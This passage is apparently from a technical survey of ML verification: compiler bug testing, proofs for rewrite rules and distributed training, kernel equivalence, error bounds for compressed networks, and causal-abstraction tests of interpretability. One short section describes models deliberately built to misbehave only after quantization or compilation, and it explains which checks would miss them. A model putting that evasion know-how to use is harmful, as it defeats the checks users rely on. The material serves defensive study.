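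Like C compilers, XLA has bugs. Some crash the compiler or the compiled program. The worst let the program finish normally with wrong numbers, which can look like an unstable training run or a slightly weaker model. XLA's developers run nearly 200,000 test cases on every type of hardware XLA supports, which takes over a million test runs. Silent errors still get through because there are far too many ways to fuse and divide operations for tests to cover them all, and some errors become visible only late in a long training run.

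Google responded with more ambitious testing. One tool, inspired partly by Csmith, generates random programs. Another tries unusual settings in search of faster ones and compares the outputs. AI agents also read the compiler's code, write tests aimed at its weak points, and draft repairs for people to approve. According to Cano and colleagues, this work has led to fixes for more than 142 compiler bugs, and another 103 findings are under review.

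A network can also change by accident outside the compiler. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to test the whole training process, from the data to the version that users reach. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent.

Some of Plumbline's checks are exact. Before a framework loads a saved network, Plumbline sets every weight to "not a number", so any weight the framework fails to load is easy to spot. To test the export of a finished model, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero, which should change nothing, and then requires the exported weights to match the originals bit for bit. Rounding rules out an exact check of the training step itself, so Plumbline accepts an error there of up to four times the noise it has measured. A fault with a smaller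 effect could pass.

A proof can avoid this problem by comparing formulas instead of rounded numbers, and it covers every input.

### Rewrite rules for tensors of any size

XLA's algebraic simplifier contains hundreds of rules that each replace a small piece of a graph with one that takes less computation. Most are supposed to work for tensors with any number of axes of any length. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is risky to check a rule on only a few shapes, giving an example that is correct for tensors with one axis but wrong for those with two.

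The left side of the rule keeps the first half of a tensor along each axis. The right side keeps every second element along each axis. Both sides then write a zero wherever all of an element's positions, counting from 0, are at least 1. Given the list 5, 6, 7, 8, the left side keeps 5, 6 and the right side keeps 5, 7. Both then become 5, 0. But a four-by-four table of the numbers from 1 to 16 gives these results:

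```
Left side:    1  2        1  2
              5  6   ->   5  0

Right side:   1  3        1  3
              9 11   ->   9  0
```

No tool can check every number of axes separately, because there are infinitely many. Arora and colleagues proved that each rule has a limit. If the rule holds for every number of axes up to the limit, it holds for any number. Their tool, TensorRight, calculates the limit and uses an SMT solver to check the cases up to it, with the lengths of the axes left as unknowns.

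TensorRight could express 121 of the 175 XLA rules studied and proved 115, almost all in under a second. The closest earlier automatic system could express only 18, and its proofs covered only tensors of fixed size. TensorRight does not support operations such as reshape, which depend on the order of the numbers in memory.

A proof can also let developers make a rule more general. One XLA rule merges padding, which adds extra elements to a tensor, into the operation that follows. The rule applies only to padding at the edges. Its developers wrote in a code comment about padding between elements that "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved a version of the rule that handles both kinds of padding.

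Each of these proofs shows that a rule is correct for every graph it applies to, like the proof of a pass in a verified compiler. It does not cover the C++ code that applies the rule, so a mistake in that code can still produce a wrong graph.

### Splitting a matrix product over two devices

Most of the work in a large network consists of multiplying tables of numbers, or matrices. To get one entry of the product A · B, one takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies them pair by pair and adds the results:

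```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     A · B = 19 22
    3 4         7 8             43 50
```

The top left entry, for example, is 1 · 5 + 2 · 7 = 19. Suppose two devices share the work. Device 0 gets the first column of A and the first row of B, and device 1 gets the rest:

| | Part of A | Part of B | Partial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device 0 | 1, 3 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 / 15, 18 |
| Device 1 | 2, 4 | 7, 8 | 14, 16 / 28, 32 |

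The product is the sum of the two partial results, so the devices perform an "all-reduce", which adds the results and gives every device the total.

If C is the product on a single device, and C₀ and C₁ are the tables on the two devices, the simulation relation is C = C₀ + C₁ before the all-reduce and C = C₀ = C₁ after it. Both equations hold for any numbers in A and B. If a programmer forgets the all-reduce, device 0 continues with the table whose rows are 5, 6 and 15, 18. That table has the right shape, so the program doesn't crash, but the second equation fails.

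Other ways of splitting the work need other relations. If each device has all of A and one column of B, each computes one column of the product. These columns must then be placed side by side, not added.

Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) check relations of this kind in *TrainVerify* for a complete training step, including the calculation of the weight changes and the update. They built their tool into nnScaler, a framework that splits a network automatically. The framework used to discard its information about how each piece relates to the original tensor, so they changed it to keep a record.

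TrainVerify uses the record to cut both graphs into matching stages. For each stage, a solver assumes the inputs are related as recorded and tries to prove that the outputs are too. The stages chain together like the squares of a simulation proof, and many processors can check them at once.

A single stage can still involve millions of numbers, so TrainVerify shrinks the tensors before it calls the solver. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, so a small matrix is as informative as a large one if it keeps enough of that formula. For instance, each row of A must keep at least two entries, because a single entry would leave nothing to add. Lu and colleagues proved that a result for the small tensors also holds for the full-sized ones.

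Lu and colleagues used this method to verify training plans for Llama 3 (405 billion weights) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). Verifying the largest models took up to half a day. Mistakes in splitting are common enough to justify the effort, and the researchers counted 79 in the records of three training systems.

The proof shows only that many devices together compute the same training step that one enormous device would. It doesn't cover what the network learns from that step, or the kernels and communication software that carry it out.

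Engineers sometimes deliberately split a network in a way that doesn't exactly preserve its behavior. Models such as DeepSeek-V3 send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the network, and developers often restrict the choice to parts on nearby machines to reduce communication. TrainVerify can handle this if the user tells it to check a version without the restriction, but the proof then gives no evidence that the restriction is harmless.

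### Comparing whole graphs

In *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object to TrainVerify because many production frameworks keep no record of how the pieces relate, and because solvers can take days on very large models. Their tool, Scalify, applies equality saturation to both graphs together. The graphs are equivalent if their final outputs end up in the same group of equal expressions.

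Scalify checks the network layer by layer. Large models repeat the same kind of layer many times, so Scalify can often reuse an earlier result. It verified Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights within minutes on an ordinary machine. It also found five previously unknown bugs in two of Amazon's frameworks, and 17 of 19 known bugs that Zulkifli and colleagues reproduced from earlier studies.

One bug in an Amazon framework came from confusing two ways to rearrange a table. Reshaping keeps the numbers in order and changes where the rows break, while transposing turns rows into columns:

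```
Original      Reshaped      Transposed
1 2 3         1 2           1 4
4 5 6         3 4           2 5
              5 6           3 6
```

The code used a wrong reshape in place of a reshape followed by a transpose. Both give results of the same shape, so the framework raised no error, but the model gave wrong answers. The developers took a long time to find the mistake, though the code was easy to fix after that.

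Scalify can reject a correct graph if it lacks a rule or if two layers are equal only when taken together. When it rejects a graph, it reports the operations it could not match and the lines of code they came from.

Rewrite rules are harder to prepare when no compiler turned one version into the other. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers library contains reference versions of many models, and other programmers wrote faster versions for a system called vLLM. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares such pairs with a tool called Emerge. Emerge runs both versions on the same input, looks for intermediate tensors whose values agree to within about 1%, and uses these matches to propose new rewrite rules. In the small language model GPT-2, for example, it finds that one version stores a table of weights transposed.

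Emerge then tries to prove each rule with an SMT solver. Some of vLLM's kernels, including the attention kernel, are too opaque for that, so Emerge tests rules about them on random inputs. A verdict of "equivalent" that depends on such a rule is weaker than a proof. Emerge still caught 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems, which developers confirmed.

### Kernels and chips

TrainVerify assumes that a matrix multiplication kernel multiplies matrices correctly. Checking this is harder than comparing graphs, because a GPU kernel runs thousands of threads at once and their order can vary. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, built Volta, which they describe as the first equivalence checker for GPU programs.

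Volta runs each kernel once on symbols, in one fixed order, and records which memory locations each thread reads and writes. If two threads could interfere with each other, it reports an error. Otherwise, a theorem the team checked in the proof assistant Agda guarantees that every other order gives the same formula. Volta then decides whether the two kernels' formulas are equal. This took less than three minutes on each of the team's benchmarks, which included several forms of attention.

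Volta accepts only kernels whose thread count, tensor sizes and memory addresses are known in advance. Driscoll and colleagues argue that fast kernels usually meet these conditions. Volta needs no information about how a kernel was produced, which is useful now that companies use language models to write kernels.

One of their examples is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The plain version divides e raised to each score by the sum of all such powers. A faster version, from a method called FlashAttention, subtracts the largest score M from every score:

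e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + ... + e^(xₙ)) = e^(xᵢ − M) / (e^(x₁ − M) + ... + e^(xₙ − M))

The two sides are equal because each term on the right is the matching term on the left divided by e^M. Volta proves this equality even though the FlashAttention kernel computes M incrementally and corrects its running total each time M changes.

On a real processor, however, the two kernels can give different results. If the scores are 100 and 101, e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the plain kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". The FlashAttention kernel returns about 0.27 and 0.73. Volta accepts the pair because, like TrainVerify, it treats all numbers as exact.

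Requiring exact agreement between floating-point results would be too strict. Driscoll and colleagues note that optimized kernels almost never match the originals bit for bit, because dividing the work among threads changes the order of the additions. The practical choice is to prove that the formulas are equal and deal with rounding separately.

Some chips can perform a whole layer with a single built-in operation. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the compiler's code for such a layer with a formal model of the chip. Its method, Bolt, needs a person to line up the loops on the two sides and describe how the chip arranges its data. An SMT solver then completes the proof for particular tensor sizes. The hardest proof involved 29 loops, nested up to seven deep.

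### The network that people analyze and the network that runs

A proof about a network is useful only if the same network runs in practice. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) describes several ways in which the analyzed network can differ from the one that runs. Analysis tools usually work on an exported copy, which may include only the operations that ran during recording. Most tools also assume exact arithmetic. A certificate may leave out part of the workflow. The two versions may also follow different conventions about how to pad an input or which words the model may use, in which case the proof can be valid but apply to a different network from the one that runs.

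TorchLean defines the network once, in Lean, and uses that definition for running, training and analysis. The same graph can represent a calculation with exact numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers, or intervals that contain every possible result. TorchLean includes a proof that its method of calculating weight changes is correct for the operations it supports. It can also use fast GPU kernels, but these are unverified, and TorchLean labels them as such.

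TensorRight, TrainVerify, Volta and Bolt each verify a different step between the graph and the chip, but together they don't provide a single theorem like CompCert's. Each has its own definition of operations such as matrix multiplication. If two of those definitions differ in a detail, as the definitions of `select` did in different parts of LLVM, the corresponding proofs can't be combined into one that covers both steps.

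### When the two versions differ slightly

Quantization stores weights with fewer digits, so 0.4837 might become 0.48. Pruning removes weights or whole units, the parts of a layer that each produce one activation. Both reduce the resources needed to run a network, but they change its outputs even in exact arithmetic, so the definition of a match has to allow for some error.

Bisimulation is an exact relation between two systems in which each can match every step of the other. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) adapts it to neural networks by sorting the units of each layer into groups. Two units may share a group if they apply the same function σ, have the same bias (the number added before σ), and receive the same total weight from each group in the previous layer.

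Suppose units p and q share a group, so they always have the same value. In the next layer, r = ReLU(1p + 3q) and s = ReLU(2p + 2q). Both receive a total weight of 4 from the group, so they are always equal too. If p = q = 5, for example, both are 20. We can therefore merge p with q and r with s. The new connection has weight 4, and the weights from r and s to each later unit are added together. Repeating this argument layer by layer shows that the smaller network gives the same output for every input.

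Prabhakar gives an algorithm that finds the smallest network of this kind. But in many networks few units match exactly, so the algorithm may shrink the network very little. She also defines an approximate version, in which the totals and biases within a group may differ by up to δ. With δ = 0.2, units that receive weights of 0.8 and 1.0 can merge.

Unlike refinement, this looser relation is not transitive. A unit with weight 1.0 could merge with one at 0.8 or one at 1.2, but all three could not merge, because 0.8 and 1.2 are too far apart. There may therefore be several equally good smaller networks and no best one.

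*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) compares only the outputs of two networks, not their layers. It defines two networks as matching with precision ε if their outputs differ by at most ε for every input in a chosen set. To find ε, Xiang and Shao build a larger network that runs both side by side and subtracts one output from the other, then calculate how large the difference can get.

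If the small and large networks' outputs differ by at most ε on the same input, an upper limit proved for the small network's output also holds for the large network's after adding ε. For example, if ε = 0.05 and the small network's output never exceeds 0.90, the large network's output never exceeds 0.95. Xiang and Shao used this to speed up proofs about ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

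### How errors grow from layer to layer

In a compiler, a chain of exact matches stays exact. To see what happens to a chain of approximate matches, let eₖ be the largest possible difference between the two networks after layer k. Suppose that each compressed layer differs from the original layer by at most d when given the same input, and that a layer multiplies any difference in its input by at most L.

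After layer k, the difference has two parts. The layer receives inputs that already differ by up to eₖ₋₁, and it magnifies this to at most L · eₖ₋₁. Compressing the layer then adds up to d:

eₖ ≤ L · eₖ₋₁ + d

Both networks receive the same input, so e₀ = 0. The bounds for the next three layers are d, then d(1 + L), then d(1 + L + L²). After N layers, if L is not 1, the sum is:

e_N ≤ d(L^N − 1) / (L − 1)

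If L = 1, the bound is simply N · d. These are the values for d = 0.01:

| L | 12 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | about 1,400 |
| 2 | about 41 | about 10²⁸ |

An error bound of 0.12 may be tolerable, but a bound of 41 is useless if the outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1. The magnification L matters much more than the quality of the compression, because halving d only halves the bound, while lowering L from 2 to 1 in a 12-layer network makes it more than 300 times smaller.

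Simple estimates of L tend to be far too high. Prabhakar's general bound has the same form and multiplies the error by 2a at each layer (the printed theorem has 2/a, but the sum in its proof gives 2a). For ReLU networks, a is the number of units in the widest layer times the size of the largest weight. With 50 units and weights of up to 0.5, the bound multiplies the error by 50 at each layer, and after six layers it is over 300 million times the error that one layer adds.

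Such a bound assumes that every error is as large as possible and that all errors go in the same direction. Real errors partly cancel, so a huge bound means only that this proof cannot rule out a large difference between the networks.

A tool can get tighter bounds by tracking the difference between the two networks directly. Suppose the original layer computes 0.50x and the compressed one 0.48x, for x from 0 to 10. If the tool bounds each output separately, it gets ranges of 0 to 5 and 0 to 4.8, which only show that the outputs differ by at most 5. If it subtracts the two expressions first, it gets a difference of 0.02x, which is at most 0.2.

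### Certificates that cover most inputs

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, track the difference in this way. If x is the original network's activations before a layer and δ is the difference so far, then before the layer applies σ the new difference is:

(W − W′)x + W′δ + (b − b′)

Here W and b are the original weights and bias, and W′ and b′ are the compressed ones. The first and last terms are the new error from compression, written as d in the growth formula. The middle term is the magnified old error. If pruning has removed a unit, SimCert replaces it with a dummy unit that always outputs 0, so the layers still line up.

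Even with this method, a bound that holds for every input can be too loose to use, and a single bad input makes the proof fail. SimCert therefore certifies only that the two outputs differ by at most ε for at least a fraction γ of the inputs in some region. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the difference as linear functions of the input, then uses a probability theorem to estimate how often the difference stays within ε.

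The strength of the guarantee depends on the theorem used. In one of SimCert's examples, the input x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. The theorem that earlier tools used guarantees that at least 13.9% of inputs stay within ε. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for how much the difference varies, and guarantees 23.6%. Both figures are far below the true share, which is at least 78%, because the upper limit never exceeds 0.43 and the lower limit stays above −0.5 whenever x is above about −0.56. One can work this out directly when the network has a single input, but it is much harder with many inputs.

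In experiments, SimCert certified larger regions than earlier methods. The tests used networks for ACAS Xu and for two standard collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input and has six hidden layers of 50 units each. TrainVerify and Scalify check the graphs of models with hundreds of billions of weights, but they can rely on exact equations and repeated structure. Quantization changes each weight by a different amount, so a tool that bounds its effect has to use the actual weight values.

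With a probabilistic certificate, proofs about the source no longer carry over to the target. If γ is 99.9%, the two networks' outputs may differ by any amount on a thousand out of a million inputs, and the certificate does not identify which ones. An attacker can search for them. The percentage also depends on how inputs are weighted. SimCert's basic definition gives equal weight to equal volumes of the input region, but real inputs are rarely spread evenly. For a language model, nearly all random sequences of text fragments are nonsense that no user would type.

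These certificates also weaken when combined. If two successive compressions each change the output by at most 0.01 on 99% of inputs, together they guarantee only that the output changes by at most 0.02 on 98% of inputs.

Even a small ε for every input may not preserve the behavior people care about. Suppose a language model gives two possible next words scores of 2.00 and 1.99. If compression can move each score by 0.01, the second word may overtake the first, and the rest of the answer may then differ. The bound guarantees that the model still picks the same word only if the top two scores differ by more than 2ε.

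### Models prepared to change

The differences between a network and its quantized version are usually accidental, but a malicious developer can plan them. Security researchers have shown that a developer can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once a user quantizes it. They have also shown that compiling a model can change its behavior even when the compiler has no bug. A user who tests only the published version may miss these changes.

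Checks that use exact arithmetic would probably miss a change that appears during compilation. If the compiled network differs from the original only in how it rounds, the two have equal formulas, so TrainVerify, Scalify and Volta would correctly accept them as equal. Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs would also miss the change if the developer had arranged for it to appear only on unusual inputs.

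Bounding the difference between the two versions' outputs for every input in a set would expose a planned change, as long as the set includes the inputs that trigger it and the bound accounts for rounding. But for a large model, the bound would probably be so loose that a model without such a change would also fail the check. A model with the change could still pass a probabilistic check, because the inputs that trigger the change may be a tiny share of the total. Evaluators can reduce the risk by testing the compiled and quantized version that people will use, though tests can miss rare inputs.

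None of these methods helps if the original network already behaves badly. The earlier network g fits its five training examples of absolute values perfectly but returns −96 for an input of 100. Correct proofs for every step from its tensor graph down to the chip would guarantee that every copy of g also returns −96 for that input.

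## Matching a trained network to a readable algorithm

An algorithm that describes what a network has learned could serve as the source and the network as the target, even though the network came first.

A network's run fits the format of a simulation proof well. The state is the list of activations after a given layer, and each layer is one step. The abstraction map is the simulation relation, so the proof has to show that each layer matches the algorithm's next step.

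Finding the map from the algorithm's variables to the network's activations is difficult. In a compiled program, the definition of C determines what `sum` means, and the compiler assigns its value a location. For a trained network, neither a definition nor the training process specifies which activations hold x + y, if any do, so researchers propose a map and test it by experiment.

### Swapping one value between two runs

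A probe may predict x + y accurately from some activations even if the network does not use them to compute its answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) changes activations during a run to test whether the network uses them.

The theory behind this test, causal abstraction, treats the network and the algorithm as causal models. Each is a set of variables with rules that compute later variables from earlier ones. An intervention overrides a rule and sets its variable to a chosen value. The algorithm abstracts the network if this equation, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives in similar notation, holds for every permitted intervention i:

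τ(run of the network under i) = run of the algorithm under ω(i)

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) expresses many versions of this idea as natural transformations, which are defined by commuting squares.

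An interchange intervention takes the new value from a run on another input. Suppose a network adds three digits x, y and z, and the proposed algorithm first computes s = x + y and then returns s + z. The claim is that a certain group of activations, L, holds s. One test uses the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6):

1. On (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes s = 3 and returns 6.
2. On (4, 5, 6), it computes s = 9.
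3. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) again, but set s to 9. It returns 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at L with those from its run on (4, 5, 6).

The network passes if it also returns 12. If it returns 6, the swap had no effect on the answer.

Passing the test once is weak evidence, because a wrong guess about L can pass too. Suppose L holds x + z instead of x + y, and the network adds y later. The swap then gives 4 + 6 + 2 = 12, which still matches the algorithm. Using (4, 5, 7) as the second input exposes the mistake, because the algorithm returns 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 and the network returns 4 + 7 + 2 = 13.

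If the test passed for every pair of inputs, both at L and at the place that holds z, that would prove that the algorithm abstracts the network, as Geiger and colleagues explain. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs, so each place has a million ordered pairs to check, which a computer can do for a small network. But ten text fragments allow about 10⁴⁷ inputs, and so about 10⁹⁴ pairs, which is too many to check.

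A variable may also be spread over several activations. Suppose two activations hold a = s + z and b = s − z, and the network returns a. Then s is (a + b)/2 and z is (a − b)/2. On (1, 2, 3), a = 6 and b = 0. On (4, 5, 6), a = 15 and b = 3. To swap only s from the second input into the first, we keep z = 3 and set s = 9, which gives a = 12 and b = 6. The network then returns 12, which matches the algorithm's output under the same swap, whereas swapping a alone would have given 15.

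Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), automatically looks for combinations of neurons that match the algorithm's variables. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a rotation of its activations, so that swapping values along the rotated axes between two inputs produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. Because the rotation is fitted to the answers it is supposed to explain, researchers have to test it on pairs of inputs not used in training.

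### A test score

Researchers usually try a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the fraction of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

A network that makes no mistakes can still get a low score if it doesn't compute its answers the way the proposed algorithm does. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that computes "p and q" correctly for all four combinations of true and false. The algorithm has two internal variables, and each allows 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so there are 32 possible swaps. The network's output differed from the algorithm's in six of them, for a score of 26/32, or 81.25%.

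In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, without errors. They then looked for partial sums in each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they found x, y and z separately, and by layer 11, only the total remained. In the layers between, no partial sum matched the network on all pairs of inputs, although x + y did better than y + z or x + z, probably because GPT-2 has no access to z when it processes y.

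Pîslar and colleagues concluded that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combined several algorithms and chose among them according to the input. As they required higher accuracy, the combined algorithm could explain fewer inputs. An algorithm that adds all three numbers in one step scored 100% at every layer, but it has no intermediate steps, so it doesn't show how the network adds.

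Even a perfect score is a test result, because it covers only the pairs that somebody tried. It also depends only on the outputs, so it can miss internal differences that do not change them.

### Four conditions on the inside of a network

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, compare internal values as well as outputs. They divide the network into components and the algorithm into the same number of steps. For an input x:

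- T(x) is the network's final output, and Tᵢ(x) is its activations after component i.
- Aᵢ(x) is the algorithm's variables after step i, and aᵢ is that step alone.
- αᵢ is the abstraction map after component i, and γᵢ is a map in the other direction, from variables to activations.
- Rᵢ is the rest of the network after component i.

Their four axioms require these equations to hold with probability at least 1 − ε, for every i, when x comes from a chosen distribution:

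| Axiom | Equation |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Aᵢ(x) |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = aᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) |
| Prefix replaceability | T(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Aᵢ(x))) |
| Component replaceability | T(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(aᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) |

The prefix axioms are tested by running the algorithm from the beginning, so its early errors carry over into later steps. The component axioms are tested on each step alone, with fresh values from the network as its input. The equivalence axioms are tested by comparing internal values, and the replaceability axioms by putting the algorithm's values back into the network and checking whether the network's output changes.

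Component equivalence has the same shape as the compiler's commuting square:

```
activations before  --- component i --->  activations after
        |                                        |
     α(i-1)                                     α(i)
        |                                        |
        v                                        v
variables before    ----- step i ------>  variables after
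```

A compiler proof shows that the square commutes for every pair of related states. Component equivalence requires this for only a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, and researchers estimate ε by testing a sample.

### Why small errors add up

Suppose there are N components, and each square fails on at most a fraction e of inputs. If all N squares hold for some input, they join up, and the algorithm's final result matches the network's. A mismatch at the end therefore requires at least one failed square. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. If Fᵢ means that square i fails, then:

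Pr(final mismatch) ≤ Pr(F₁) + Pr(F₂) + ... + Pr(F_N) ≤ N · e

So the match holds on at least a fraction 1 − N·e of inputs. With 50 components that each fail on 2% of inputs, this lower bound is 1 − 50 · 0.02 = 0, which guarantees nothing. In the worst case, every component fails on a different 2% of inputs. If the failures were independent, all the squares would still hold on about 36% of inputs (0.98⁵⁰). Guaranteeing a match on 99% of inputs would require each of the 50 components to fail on at most 0.02% of them.

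The prefix axioms avoid this loss by measuring the accumulated error directly. The result is still a rate for one distribution of inputs, with the same weaknesses as SimCert's percentages.

### A network that checks logical formulas

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses of the form "p or q" and up to five variables. For example, "(v or w) and (w or not u)" is true if v is true and the other two variables are false. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

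From its weights and activations, they worked out a three-step algorithm:

1. Read the text and make a list of the clauses.
2. Try different assignments of true and false to the variables. In the network, 34 units do this work, and each becomes active for formulas that certain assignments make true.
3. Answer "yes" if any of the 34 units is active.

They then measured how often each equation failed. The percentages are upper limits at 95% confidence:

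| Axiom | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The algorithm read the clauses correctly in every test. In the second step, it was wrong about at least one of the 34 units for up to 18.2% of formulas. These errors rarely change the answer, because one active unit is enough for a "yes". The component errors total 18.6%, so the union bound guarantees a match on only 81.4% of formulas, but the algorithm matched the network on 98.7% in testing.

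A simpler description of the 34 units was wrong about the units more often, for up to 30.9% of formulas, but its final answer differed from the network's on only 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the more accurate description. A test of outputs alone would have favored the description that was less accurate about the network's internal values.

The results also depend on choices in the maps. If the map distinguishes "p or q" from "q or p", the error in the first step rises from 0.004% to 84.9%. In the second step, α counts a unit as active when its value is above 0.5, but γ writes a value of 2 for each active unit. Without that amplification, replacing the first two steps changes the network's answer for up to 24.9% of formulas. Both choices are reasonable, but they leave open how much a map should be allowed to ignore or amplify.

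### When the map does the work

Suppose a network stores its three digits as the single number 100x + 10y + z, so (1, 2, 3) becomes 123. A map can split this number into digits and add the first two, which gives s = 3. It can also set s to 9 and keep z = 3 by replacing 123 with 453, and the network then returns 12. Because the map does the addition, the network appears to compute x + y at this point, even if it actually adds y + z first or looks the answer up in a table.

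Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. If the maps may be any reversible functions, every algorithm for a task abstracts every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
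- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof covers interchange interventions, which take their values from runs on real inputs. The activations still contain the whole input, so the map can recover it and compute any variable of any algorithm. The map can also find activations that produce the output a swap requires, because every output is reachable. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable and show that newly initialized transformers with unlimited numerical precision almost surely lose no information.

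They then tested whether they could find such maps in practice. In one task, a language model must complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. They used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the larger ones had learned the task. Yet a flexible nonlinear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models whose weights were still random. Those models don't meet the last assumption, so the answers must have come from the map.

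The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. The map's score was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in its training. In another task, training produced no good map for one of the algorithms that the theorem covers. The score stayed at about 50%, probably because the map was too small.

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. A linear map multiplies activations by fixed numbers and adds the results, so it cannot extract x + y from 100x + 10y + z. In the experiments with Pythia, linear maps scored nearly 100% only after the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. But a linear map may miss variables that a network stores in other ways, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

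Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and compare it to an older philosophical argument that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. In their view, a match under a complicated map does show that the network implements the algorithm, but it is a good explanation only if it predicts what the network will do with new inputs. This requirement would rule out the map that failed on new names. However, successful predictions test only a sample of inputs, and a certificate has to cover every input in its domain.

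Namjoshi and Zuck proved that every correct translation between deterministic programs has a suitable relation. No choice of relation can make a wrong translation pass, because a compiler proof covers every input and fixes how the outputs correspond.

The relations in compiler proofs are also simple. An equation such as t = 4·i connects two variables whose meanings the language definitions already fix, so it cannot perform the program's computation itself. A proof that a network matches an algorithm on every input would likewise guarantee the output, whatever map it used between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. But if the map repeats the whole computation, that proof is no easier than comparing the outputs directly.

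### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated parts of a network and make them look like one variable.

The main example is the false rule that English verbs are singular after "man" and plural after "woman". Suppose one activation, g, is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but nothing later in the network uses it. The model writes "is" if another activation, n, is negative and "are" if n is positive. Both nouns are singular, so n = −1 for both.

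Now describe the same state with two new variables, u = g and v = n − g. This is a reversible linear map, because n = u + v. We run the model on "man", take u from its run on "woman", and keep v:

| Run | u = g | v = n − g | n = u + v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | −1 | 0 | −1 | is |
| "woman" | +1 | −2 | −1 | is |
| "man", with u from "woman" | +1 | 0 | +1 | are |

The swap changes the verb to "are", as the false rule predicts. The variable u therefore appears to carry gender and control the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output strongly enough. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

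The false rule is exposed when the model runs without intervention, because the model writes "is" after both nouns. A parasite feature is harder to recognize when the model gives the right answers. Sutter and colleagues searched the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 for the "carry the one" step in sums such as 27 + 64 = 91. Replacing the carry value in this sum with the value from a sum that has no carry, such as 18 + 11, should change the answer to 81. Searches using rotations had not found a variable that behaves this way, but a search using a slightly more flexible linear map did.

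The researchers then deleted the two directions that the map used. The model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed them, but not proof, because models can sometimes make up for deleted parts. In a related test, the researchers used the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, and such changes have nothing to do with carrying.

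High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network uses a variable, even with a linear map. Researchers also need to check whether the network depends on the directions the map found, and whether those directions belong together.

### Recovering programs from trained transformers

Another approach derives the program from the network's weights instead of proposing an algorithm and training a map to fit it. Thurnherr and Riesen did this for weights that Tracr had compiled from RASP programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) did it for small transformers that had learned their tasks through ordinary training.

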